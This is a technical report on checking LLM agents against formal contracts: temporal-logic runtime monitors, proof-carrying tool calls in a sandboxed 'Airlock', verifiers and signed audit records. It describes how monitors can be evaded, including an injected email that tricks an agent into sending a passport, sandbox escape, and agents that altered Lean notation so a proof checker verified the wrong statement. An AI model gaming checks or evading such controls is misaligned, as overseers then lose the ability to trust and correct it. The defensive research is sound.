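# Checking AI agents against formal behaviour contracts: proofs, runtime monitors and adversarial tests

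## What a behaviour contract for an AI agent is and how it can be checked

A behaviour contract for an AI agent states, in a language that a machine can check, what the agent may do, must do and must never do through its tools. An agent here is a language model working in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and requests an outside operation, such as a database lookup or a payment. This request is a tool call. A surrounding program runs the operation and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. A trace is the ordered record of one run, containing the tool calls, their arguments and results, and any messages the system records. Developers mostly govern agents with prose instructions in the prompt, which have no formal meaning. A contract puts some of those instructions into a form that a program can compare with a trace.

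*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a shop's customer-service agent whose contract allows it to issue a refund only after approval, and only up to $42. Suppose the agent has separate tools for looking up orders, requesting approval from a policy service, issuing refunds and messaging the customer. A customer asks for $50 back. The agent looks up the order, gets approval and proposes a $50 refund. The refund tool has not run yet, so no money has moved. A monitor, a program outside the model that checks each proposed call against the contract, can still refuse the refund.

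If the agent proposes $40 without first asking for approval, the call looks fine on its own. The fault is the missing request earlier in the trace, so the monitor has to keep track of the session. Xiao and colleagues constructed four short traces of this sort. Every call in them also occurs in some permitted trace, so a checker that looks at one call at a time misses all four.

### Preconditions and postconditions

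The oldest way to write a contract describes one operation by what must hold before it runs (the precondition) and what must hold after (the postcondition). Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, traces the idea through three articles: Alan Turing's on checking a large routine (1949), Robert Floyd's on assigning meanings to programs (1967), and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. This covers only runs in which Q finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition.

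In Hoare's notation the refund rule becomes:

approved(order) ∧ 0 < amount ≤ 42 { issue_refund(order, amount) } refunded(order) = old refunded(order) + amount

The precondition comes before the braces and the postcondition after them. In the postcondition, "old" marks the value before the call. The contract treats approval as a fact about the current state, so some part of the system has to record it when it happens.

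Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned such assertions into a method for building software from parts. He compared the method to a contract with a Paris courier. The client provides a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but has no obligation if the parcel is heavier. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition and the called routine must then satisfy the postcondition. A precondition violated at run time is therefore a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer also told programmers to put each condition either in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, but not both, because redundant checks make software more complex and so less reliable.

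That last piece of advice fits agents badly. Meyer's caller is a program that someone can repair after an assertion fails. When the caller is a language model, there is no faulty line to correct, and the model may make the same bad call again in another conversation. Agent contracts can keep Meyer's division of blame, but they need a check on every call, however well the agent has behaved so far.

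*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies design by contract to single model calls. The software first checks that the input has the right type and meets the precondition. The model then generates an output, and the software tests it against the postcondition. If a test fails, the model tries again with a prompt that includes the new error message and earlier ones, up to a set number of attempts. A fallback method runs at the end whether or not validation succeeded, and it can return a safe default. For example, a contract for the step that drafts a refund decision could require an order number and an amount of at most $42. A draft of $50 would go back for correction, and after the last failed attempt the fallback could return "no refund".

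Leoveanu-Condrei treats success on each call as a chance event, and the software estimates the success rate over a sliding window of recent calls. He gives no formal guarantee and leaves a machine-checked proof of the design to future work. Each contract also covers only a single call. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, objects that such contracts do not cover behaviour over many turns. He proposes a contract for whole sessions with four parts: preconditions, invariants that must hold throughout, governance policies on actions, and recovery steps for when a softer rule fails.

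### Assumptions and guarantees

Makers of cars and aircraft faced a related problem earlier, because they assemble subsystems from many manufacturers and each subsystem works properly only if the others do. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) defines an assume-guarantee contract as a statement of what a component expects of its environment and what the component must deliver. Xiao and colleagues build on the monograph *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the general theory.

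Formally, a contract is a triple (V, A, G). V is a set of variables, for an agent a set of statements that the monitor can test. A is the set of behaviours allowed to the environment, and G is the set of behaviours that count as keeping the guarantee. A component M satisfies the contract when

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (complement of A)

Every trace that M can produce either satisfies the guarantee or comes from a run in which the environment violated the assumption. In the shop example, the assumption is that the policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

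Because of the union in that formula, an agent keeps its contract whenever the assumption fails. If an intruder takes over the policy service and makes it approve everything, an agent that pays out on those approvals has kept its contract while the shop loses money. The agent is rightly not to blame, but the contract protects the shop only while the assumption holds. Two checks catch the worst drafting errors. A contract is consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. If the assumption is impossible, the complement of A contains every behaviour, so every agent satisfies the contract.

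Xiao and colleagues assign the agent's own calls, arguments and call counts to the agent, and tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions to the environment. A customer's request for a refund is user input, but it still appears inside the guarantee as a trigger, because it creates a duty during the run. The agent can request approval, but only the environment can grant it. A contract that tests only whether the agent called the approval tool would therefore let a refund through after the policy service had refused.

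### Formulas over a trace

The third form describes the whole trace. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The original version covers infinite runs. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies the version for finite runs, which suits an agent session.

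| Operator | When it is true at a position in the trace | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds here and at every later position | G(refund → amount ≤ 42): no refund exceeds $42 |
| F p (eventually) | p holds here or at some later position | F confirm: the customer gets a confirmation at some point |
| X p (next) | there is a next position and p holds there | G(refund → X confirm): the action right after any refund is a confirmation |
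| p U q (until) | q holds here or later, and p holds at every position before that | ¬refund U approved: no refund comes before approval, and approval does come |

Positions count the agent's actions in the scheme of Xiao and colleagues. The result of a tool call joins the record of that call and takes up no position of its own, so "next" means the agent's next action. The approval half of the rule, in the form they give for ordering rules, combines with the limit as follows:

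((¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

The part "∨ G ¬refund" allows sessions in which no refund is ever made. Plain "until" requires an approval to occur, so without this part a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would end in violation. Adding it turns the operator into what logicians call "weak until", which holds if approval comes before any refund or if no refund ever comes. Xiao and colleagues use the stricter version in their $42 example, which does require an approval.

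A session with a lookup, an approval and a $40 refund, in that order, satisfies the formula. If the refund comes before the approval, the session violates the formula at the second action, and the later approval doesn't undo the violation. If the order is correct but the refund is $50, the session violates the formula at the third action.

A fourth session consists of a lookup, an approval and then five refunds of $40. It also satisfies the formula, because one approval permits refunds for the rest of the session and the limit applies to each refund separately. Adding a limit on the count, such as G(number of refunds ≤ 1), would rule this session out. Checking that the refund and the approval name the same order would prevent an approval for one order from being used to refund another. The logic does no arithmetic here. The monitor uses the proposed call and its own counters to work out whether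 "amount ≤ 42" is true, and the formula uses only the result. A standard construction compiles the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the trace one action at a time.

The three forms combine easily. For example, a precondition on the refund tool can be written as the temporal formula G(refund → precondition), and Xiao and colleagues write both the assumption and the guarantee of each contract as temporal formulas.

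### What a monitor can stop and what it can only report

The shop's rule could also require the agent to send the customer a confirmation after every refund, written G(refund → F confirm). A monitor cannot enforce this clause in the same way as the others because of the distinction between safety and liveness, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise.

A safety property requires that nothing forbidden happens. If a run violates it, some finite beginning of that run has no continuation that satisfies the property. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Both definitions concern infinite runs, so a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property,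 and "until" was one of their examples. In ¬refund U approved, the safety part is that no refund precedes approval, and the liveness part is that approval eventually comes. The weak version of "until" keeps only the safety part.

The rule "get approval before refunding" is a safety property because a violation happens at an exact moment, when the agent issues the first unapproved refund. The everyday meanings of "bad things" and "good things" can mislead here, since the rule sounds like a demand for something good.

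*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) concludes that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a mechanism cannot see future steps, so it must judge a run by its beginning alone, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. The $50 refund meets both conditions because no later action can make a trace containing it acceptable, so the monitor refuses the call before the tool runs.

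The missing confirmation is different because, although the trace fails the clause just after the refund, the agent's next action could fix that. The monitor has to wait, because halting the run then would make the failure permanent. Xiao and colleagues keep such a contract in a state called ACTIVE, meaning that nothing has yet gone irreparably wrong. When the session is about to end, their monitor reminds the agent of every duty still open. If the agent still does not act, the verdict becomes FAIL. By then the customer's refund has gone out without a confirmation, and the monitor has accurately reported the failure but not prevented it.

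Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. In Schneider's example, "nobody may wait forever for a resource" is a liveness property, while "nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite time. The shop could likewise require the confirmation as the agent's next action. Xiao and colleagues' monitor would then reject any other action, but the agent could still stop without confirming. A ten-minute limit is even harder to enforce, because the monitor cannot keep time from passing. Schneider noted that mechanisms of this kind cannot enforce every safety property. A monitor that could send the confirmation itself would avoid this problem, but it would then be acting for the shop as well as guarding it.

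Some requirements cannot be judged from a single run. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a secret value leaks into an output depends on what the output would have been in other runs. The same problem arises if a shop wants its agent to treat customers alike whatever their surname. One trace shows one customer getting a refund, and only a comparison across many traces could reveal a difference in treatment.

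### Contracts that limit resources

An agent can obey every rule about refunds and still do damage by running too long. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification, in a loop that ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. The paper's contract has seven parts: the permitted input, the required output, the skills the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, criteria for success, and conditions that end the contract regardless of success. Budgets can cover tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls, repeated attempts or money. If an agent delegates work to others, the budgets it gives them must not total more than its own.

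"Total tokens never exceed the budget" is a safety property, but the monitor can count a model call's tokens only when the call returns. It can block later calls, but it cannot stop a single call from exceeding the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. In their 50 trials of delegated work, the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. That result is close to guaranteed, because the software checks the sum as it hands out the budgets.

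Ye and Tan's largest reduction in token use came on 70 programming problems, which a pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, attempted with and without a contract. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The agents under contract also saw their remaining budget in the prompt and had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the token limit. Bhardwaj regards these contracts, which limit how much an agent may consume, as a complement to his own, which govern how it must act.

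### Contracts on actions and contracts on reasoning

The phrase "formal reasoning contract" has no settled meaning. It can mean a contract that logic tools can reason about, like the refund formula, or a contract on the model's intermediate reasoning, the steps it writes down before it acts. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach of the second kind. It converts each reasoning step into an intent paired with an executable constraint. A validator for the domain evaluates the constraint, so the search for a plan considers only actions that the constraints allow.

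Good reasoning does not guarantee good actions, however. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) defines an inferred step as sound if it follows from its cited premises under some accepted rule of inference, and adds that a chain of sound steps can still start from a misread premise. An agent that misreads the refund limit as $420 can soundly infer that a $50 refund is allowed. A contract on the refund call blocks that refund however the agent arrived at it. The same contract allows an approved $40 refund even if the agent's reasoning was muddled. Most work on checking agents that act through tools concerns contracts on actions, and this report uses "contract" in that sense from here on.

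The proofs are also about actions, and none of these methods proves a theorem about the neural network itself. Hoare could reason from the text of a program by attaching assertions to its statements. A language model is also a computation, but its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no one could attach an assertion about approval to any of them. A proof that the network never *proposes* an unapproved refund would have to cover everything a customer might type. It is far easier to prove that no unapproved refund *goes through*, whatever the network proposes. For that, every refund must pass through the monitor, the monitor must apply the rule correctly, and the record it reads must be accurate.

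This is why Xiao and colleagues can reuse one set of contracts across models, as long as the tools stay the same. Their contracts do not catch harm done through the meaning of free text. For example, an agent can promise a customer $500 in a chat message without calling a refund tool. Xiao and colleagues leave such cases to a separate content check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), draws a similar boundary by excluding neural-network verification unless someone has applied it to an agent's plans.

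### Kinds of evidence

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by whether they happen before the agent acts, while it acts, or afterwards on the recorded trace. A check's result also depends on the kind of evidence behind it, and each kind suits a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can settle for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Proof | Does every run that the formal model allows keep the rule, given the proof's assumptions? |
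| Controlled experiment | On the same tasks, how do violations and completed tasks change when a monitor is switched on? |
| Adversarial search | Can anyone find a counterexample, that is, a concrete message, tool result or trace that breaks the rule? |
| Statistical estimate | In what share of runs does the agent break the rule, and how uncertain is that figure? |
| Field record | What have agents and monitors done with real customers and real money? |
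| Review | Across all published studies, how strong is the support for each general claim? |

A proof can be about the monitor, a plan, a set of rules or, if the system requires a proof with each action, a single tool call. In every case, it relies on a formal model of the tools. If the real refund tool adds a shipping fee that its model leaves out, the customer receives more than $42 even though the proof is valid. Fidelity is how accurately a model describes its tool. Adequacy is a separate property, which a contract has if following it protects what its authors wanted to protect. The five refunds of $40 show a failure of adequacy, because the formula permits them and the shop presumably would not.

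The kinds of evidence also go out of date at different rates. A proof about the monitor still holds after a change of language model, because it doesn't depend on the model, but it may fail when the shop updates its refund tool. A violation rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for its successor, and even rewording the prompt can change it. Continuous checking therefore means monitoring the agent while it operates and repeating the affected tests and proofs whenever the model, prompt, tools or rules change.

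## Proofs attached to each action

The monitor in the refund example itself checks whether each call may run. That suits a rule such as "no refund above $42", but someone has to write a rule that a program can evaluate on the spot, and be confident that no call it permits leads to harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties instead write down only what must stay true. The agent has to prove that each call it proposes keeps those things true, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs.

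### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying contracts

The idea goes back to George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which dealt with running programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Necula demonstrated this with packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, and checking the proofs took milliseconds. In *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Owners could replace a faulty contract, but only with a version proven to meet the original specification.

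An agent has no finished program to submit, because it chooses each step after reading the result of the last. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore attach a proof to each tool call. A contract runs as follows:

1. The parties sign the contract. It contains clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal whose achievement earns the payment, and terms for ending the contract if the agent never reaches the goal.
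2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the money, documents and passwords the contract covers. Both parties can verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign.
3. The agent proposes a tool call and submits a proof with it.
4. The Airlock derives the statement that the proof has to establish. It uses the clauses, a formal model of what the tool can do, and the information the agent had when it made the request. The agent has no say in the statement, since it could otherwise prove something true but irrelevant.
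5. A proof checker goes through the proof. If every step is valid, the call runs and the agent gets the result. If not, nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message. It can then repair the proof or choose another action.

Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs its own control step, which reads the current state and then waits, corrects something or closes the contract.

### The travel contract

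Ciliberto and colleagues use one example throughout. A family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The clauses are:

spent ≤ 2,000 EUR ∧ passport recipients ⊆ {consulate} ∧ every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7

The goal is a booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 EUR, which goes to the agency when the agent proves it has reached the goal. The family cannot veto that payment. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back. Hotel ratings come from an "expert", in this case a specific language model with a specific prompt, which both parties agree on at signing.

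The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 EUR, because that hotel pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the clause on ratings would be false after the booking and no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. It then asks about the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and books the first night there for 900 EUR.

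Once the agent has committed 900 EUR, it can prove a further booking safe only if the new total is at most 2,000 EUR and the hotel's rating is at least 7. The amount added for the booking is the most it can cost, including fees.

| Proposed booking for night 2 | What the proof must establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 500 EUR | 1,400 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | True, so the agent can prove it |
| Aurora, 1,100 EUR | 2,000 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | True, although nothing remains for night 3 |
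| Aurora, 1,200 EUR | 2,100 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | False, so no proof exists |
| Belvedere, 260 EUR | 1,160 ≤ 2,000 and 5 ≥ 7 | False, so no proof exists |

A fixed rule of at most 600 EUR per night would also protect the budget, but it would forbid spending 900, 500 and 500 EUR, which comes to only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule can permit more calls than theirs does, given the same tool models and the same information. The advantage is small in this example, because a monitor with a running total could check "spent + amount ≤ 2,000" without any proof, once somebody had worked out that this was the right test. Proofs become more useful when the clauses are too complicated to reduce to such a test.

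Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent believes it and calls the tool that sends the passport. In the tool's model, x@visa.io may be among the passport's recipients once the call starts. The proof would therefore have to show that x@visa.io belongs to a set whose only member is the consulate. That is false however convincing the email was, so the call cannot run, and the Airlock does not need to detect that the message is an attack.

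This protection also depends on the design of the tools. Every tool that can transmit the passport has to record the recipient, and the agent must never see the contents of the file. An agent that could read the passport number could include it in another tool call, such as a note to a hotel.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each step does follow, whereas finding one means choosing the steps from an enormous number of possibilities. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this difference in difficulty to the P versus NP question in computer science. In a rich enough logic, no program can decide every statement correctly, even though a simple program can check any proof it is given.

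The implementation uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean's existing automation can prove routine arithmetic such as 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000. For harder statements, the agent can use a separate AI system that specialises in proofs. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so it doesn't matter who found it or how.

Searching takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Each request therefore specifies the state reading it is based on and the number n of control steps for which it should stay valid. The proof must cover every state that could arise within n control steps. A larger n gives the agent more time but adds more states to cover, so the statement to be proved may become false. For example, if hotel prices can rise by 10 EUR per control step, an agent that wants five steps must allow for an increase of 50 EUR.

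It is still unclear how well this works in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues don't measure how often agents find the proofs they need, how long that takes or how many tasks the agents complete. They leave these measurements to a future evaluation, which they say should report completed tasks alongside violations, since a system could avoid all violations by rejecting every call.

### The main theorems

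The theorems concern states. A state s is what the tools would report at a given moment, such as the amount spent and the bookings made. C(s) means that the clauses hold in s. For a tool with input i, the model D(i, s, s′) means that a call starting in state s may pass through or end in state s′. A call is admissible in s when

∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The first half requires the model to list at least one outcome for the call. The second half requires the clauses to hold in every state the call might produce. Without the first half, a call with no listed outcomes would satisfy the second half automatically, and the Airlock would let it through.

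The agent may not know the exact state, since the contract can hide parts of it. If v is what the agent can see, it has to prove

∀s (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) → the call is admissible in s)

where s ranges over the states in which the contract is active. Suppose the agent could see only that spending so far lies somewhere between 800 and 1,000 EUR. It would have to prove the next booking safe for the worst case, so it could book for at most 1,000 EUR even if the true total were 800.

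The first theorem is that, if the clauses hold when the contract starts, they hold at every instant until it closes:

C(s(τ)) for every time τ from start to close

This is true for any sequence of requests and any attempted proofs, because every operation leaves the clauses true. The control step that starts the contract produces a state that satisfies them. The designers prove once, in advance, that each later control step keeps them true. Each tool call keeps them true because the checker has accepted a proof that it does.

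"Every instant" includes the middle of a call. A payment that exceeded the budget would count as a violation even if it was refunded a minute later, so the agent could not make it. Ye and Tan's monitor measured a call's usage only after the call ended. Here, the tool's model would have to include the largest amount the call could use, and the agent could not start the call if that amount exceeded the remaining budget.

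The control step needs similar care. One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs jobs on rented computers, where stopping the jobs takes time and costs money. A clause keeps enough money aside for the control step to shut everything down. It requires b + rh ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r is the highest rate at which the jobs can run up charges, h is the time needed to stop them and B is the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the bill is 80 EUR, and the jobs cost 10 EUR a minute and take one minute to stop. The left side is 90, so the clause holds. If the agent wants to launch more jobs and raise the rate to 30 EUR a minute, the left side becomes 110 and the call cannot run, even though the agent has spent only 80 EUR.

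The second theorem is about how a contract ends. It can end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void, because the conditions for starting it were not met.
- It is settled, and the goal held when settlement began.
- It is terminated, after a control step found one of the agreed reasons.

If the contract has a deadline, the theorem guarantees that settlement or termination begins by then. This is possible because the Airlock can start the refund itself, without waiting for the agent to act. But no theorem guarantees that the agent will ever book the hotels, or that the bank will complete a transfer once the Airlock has requested it.

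A further theorem, which needs more assumptions than the others, extends the result from the records to the real world. If those assumptions hold, the family's actual money and passport are safe at every instant, and the rooms and visa exist when settlement begins.

The project's public repository contains a Lean 4 version of the framework, with formal definitions, checked proofs and explicit assumptions, and it matches these to the results in the paper. The paper does not list which theorems the Lean version covers. Lean can confirm only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It cannot check whether the assumptions hold in practice, for example whether a hotel keeps its bookings.

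### What each assumption protects

Ciliberto and colleagues number seven assumptions. The fixed expert is not one of them, but the travel contract depends on it just as much.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can happen in the travel contract if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The agent "proves" that 2,100 ≤ 2,000 and overspends |
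| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can bring about | The booking tool can add a second night that its model leaves out, and the total passes 2,000 EUR despite a valid proof |
| Start and control | The contract starts with its clauses true, and the control step keeps them true | The control step waits too long, and day 30 passes with the contract still open |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe, once and in time | The agent proves a 500 EUR booking safe, and a 5,000 EUR booking runs |
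| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | The hotel cancels a room, the record still shows it as held, and the agency gets its 300 EUR |
| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses secures what the parties wanted to protect | The agent books hotels in three different cities, since no clause mentions location |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the card number and pays a hotel directly |
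| Fixed expert | The agreed procedure gives ratings that the parties can rely on | A hotel writes its description to impress the rating model and gets an 8 for a bad room |

Coverage and fidelity are two halves of one requirement, that the formal picture should match reality. The payment example in the paper's appendix shows how a designer can secure it, and where that effort runs out. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it writes the maximum amount into a ledger. It never deletes an entry, even if the request times out, because the charge may still arrive. For every instruction this gives

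amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved

Adding up all the instructions shows that the family never pays more than the ledger's total, and the clause keeps that total at or below 2,000 EUR. The Airlock's developers can prove that the total stays within 2,000 EUR, because that depends on their own code. But the family's payments stay within the total only if the payment company respects its own limits. If the company lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%, the Airlock has to reserve 1,155 EUR for a payment of 1,100 EUR. The designer has to learn this from the company's terms, because it can't be learned from a proof.

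If isolation fails, several other assumptions may fail with it. Suppose the agent can pay a hotel directly while the control step is running. If the ledger doesn't change, it no longer matches the world, so the fidelity assumption fails. If the ledger does change, the control step's model has to allow for the agent's direct payments, and then nobody can prove that the control step stays within the budget. Including everything the agent might do in every tool's model would leave no call provably safe if the agent could break the budget at any moment, so the agent could do nothing useful. The practical answer is to restrict the agent's access, usually by running it in a sandbox with no network connection of its own.

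A sandboxed agent may still need a connection to the outside, because many agents use a language model that runs on another company's servers. Everything the agent reads then goes to that company, even if every tool call has a proof. The parties have to decide whether to accept this or run the model on a machine they control.

The expert is the weakest part of the arrangement. Recording its first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a favourable rating, but the record shows only which procedure gave the rating. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest trying a proposed expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing. This makes a system whose appeal was proof depend partly on testing, and the clause on ratings can be no more reliable than the test results.

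### A verifier that needs no proof

Some constraints are simple enough for a program to check directly. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers problems such as charging a household battery and scheduling power stations, where equations determine exactly whether an action is feasible. An untrusted source, which can be a language model, a simple rule or an attacker, drafts several actions in advance without supplying a proof. A trusted verifier simulates the draft and stops at the first action that breaks a constraint.

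The verifier's approval is not enough, because a feasible plan can still be wasteful. The system executes the longest feasible beginning of the draft that also passes a cost test:

g + V̂(end) ≤ V̂(start) + τ|V̂(start)|

Here g is the cost of the drafted actions, and V̂ estimates the cost that a trusted but slow solver would incur from a given state until the end of the episode. The tolerance τ is the maximum extra cost allowed. If no part of the draft passes, the solver chooses the next action.

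Zhou and colleagues call the extra cost, compared with using the solver at every step, regret. They prove that

regret ≤ Σ τ|V(start)| + (2 + τ) · ε · (number of accepted drafts) + Σ ρ

V is the solver's true remaining cost, and ε is the largest error in the estimate V̂ at the points where accepted drafts begin and end. The first sum runs over the accepted drafts. The last covers any extra cost at the steps where the solver took over, and is zero if the solver keeps to its original plan. Errors in V̂ affect the bound because the cost test uses the estimate once at each end of the draft and once more in the tolerance. Suppose the solver would spend 100 EUR in total, τ is 0.04 and ε is 1 EUR. If the system accepts two drafts, one starting with 100 EUR of cost remaining and the other with 50 EUR, the bound is 4 + 2 + 2 × 2.04 = 10.08 EUR above the solver's cost.

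Zhou and colleagues tested the system against four hand-built attackers on the battery problem. When the attackers' actions ran directly, they violated constraints in all 30 episodes. Behind the verifier, no violations got through, and the extra cost was at most 11.9%. A stronger attacker replanned at every step with knowledge of the verifier, the cost test and the equations. Running directly, it caused a violation in all 100 battery episodes and all 50 power-station episodes. Behind the verifier it caused none, but it forced the system to call the solver at every step, so the drafts saved no time.

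The zeros are expected from the design, since an infeasible action cannot run if the verifier is exact and the solver always has a feasible alternative. The experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The cost results are more informative because the cost guarantee depends on an estimate. A neural network trained to propose expensive but feasible actions raised costs by 57% when its actions ran directly, but by only 1.4% when the cost test checked them first. On the power-station problem, however, an attacker with no limit on the costs it could propose got past the planned cost allowance entirely, although it still violated no constraint.

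That second result bears on the strongest form of the cost guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability and uses an error ε estimated from earlier data. Zhou and colleagues assume that the states in that data are statistically interchangeable with those the system meets in use. An attacker who chooses the actions also influences which states come up, and so could make the assumption false. The safety guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because the verifier never uses the estimate. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping the estimate out of the safety check because, if a learned score with error ε decides what is feasible, an action that misses the threshold by less than ε may get through.

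When the verifier rejects a battery schedule, the solver can always supply a feasible one. The travel contract has no such fallback, so the family may have nowhere to stay if the Airlock rejects a hotel.

### Signed records of what happened

Both systems decide whether to allow an action before it runs. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) is about showing an auditor or a court afterwards what an agent did and who allowed it. "Proof" in the title means signed evidence, not a logical derivation of the kind Lean checks.

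The design separates four jobs. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each one and signs its decision. An effector, the only component with the passwords needed to change anything, carries out the allowed actions. A recorder logs everything in a chain of entries, each containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

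A validator then makes five checks on the finished record:

- The run began with a signed approval under a contract that was in force.
- Every action with an effect points to a signed decision whose scope covers that action.
- No effect follows from a denied request.
- The chain of fingerprints and signatures is intact.
- The recorded inputs, tool descriptions and software versions match those declared for the run, so that an auditor can replay it.

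Rhodes and Kang prove a bound on the chance that an attacker produces a record that passes all five checks although one of the promised properties is false:

chance ≤ (chance of breaking the cryptography) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term is negligible if the signatures and fingerprints are sound. The other three cover failures in how an organisation runs the system: an action that never entered the record (ε_tc), an input that nobody declared (ε_dep) and a faulty clock (ε_clock). Rhodes and Kang give no values for these three, so the bound cannot be calculated from the paper, but an organisation can still use it to see where to look for weaknesses. For example, if somebody leaks the effector's password, an intruder can act without leaving any entry, and the remaining record will pass every check.

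In a prototype on one computer, record-keeping added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, both for a single short action (from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds) and for a batch of 50 parallel ones (from 61.2 to 63.9). In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the validator rejected every altered record and every record of an action that had bypassed the gateway. It also accepted every untouched record. Rhodes and Kang note that these results confirm that the mechanism works but do not measure security, since none of the simulated attackers had broken a signature or stolen a password.

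For the family, such a record would show that the gateway allowed a 900 EUR booking at the Aurora on a certain date, and under which contract. It would not show that the booking stayed within the budget unless the gateway's rules checked for that. If a contract authorises a harmful action, the record of that action will still be valid. The Airlock's own log provides stronger evidence because it stores each accepted request with its proof, so anyone with the contract and the tool models could rerun the checker years later.

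### What "for every agent" means

Ciliberto and colleagues state their guarantees for every agent, including a malicious one. Isolation does most of the work in that claim. They prove that if the agent can affect the system only by submitting requests, then anything a tool can do while some agent α is running, it could also do with no agent present:

effects of the tool with agent α ⊆ effects of the tool with no agent

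Designers can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, for the tools alone, without studying the agent. The only remaining channel is the requests themselves, which the checker and the Airlock's main program guard.

The assumptions don't mention the agent, but it can still affect whether they are true. An agent that is good at finding flaws in operating systems may escape a sandbox that would hold a mediocre programmer. A bug in a proof checker is also more dangerous when the agent is skilled at looking for one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents changed the notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs, so the checker no longer examined the intended statement. They recommend building the statement directly in the checker's internal language, out of the agent's reach, and suggest requiring several independent checkers to agree. The theorems don't need to be proved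 again for a more capable model, but the sandbox and the checker should be retested.

The claims for the other two systems are similar, and so are their limits. Zhou and colleagues' safety result holds for any source of proposals if the verifier is exact and the solver always has a feasible action. Their verifier rejected every unsafe draft even when they added random noise to its predictions, but random noise is a weaker test than an attacker who knows where the predictions are wrong. Rhodes and Kang's bound covers any attacker with realistic computing power, as long as the effector's passwords stay secret.

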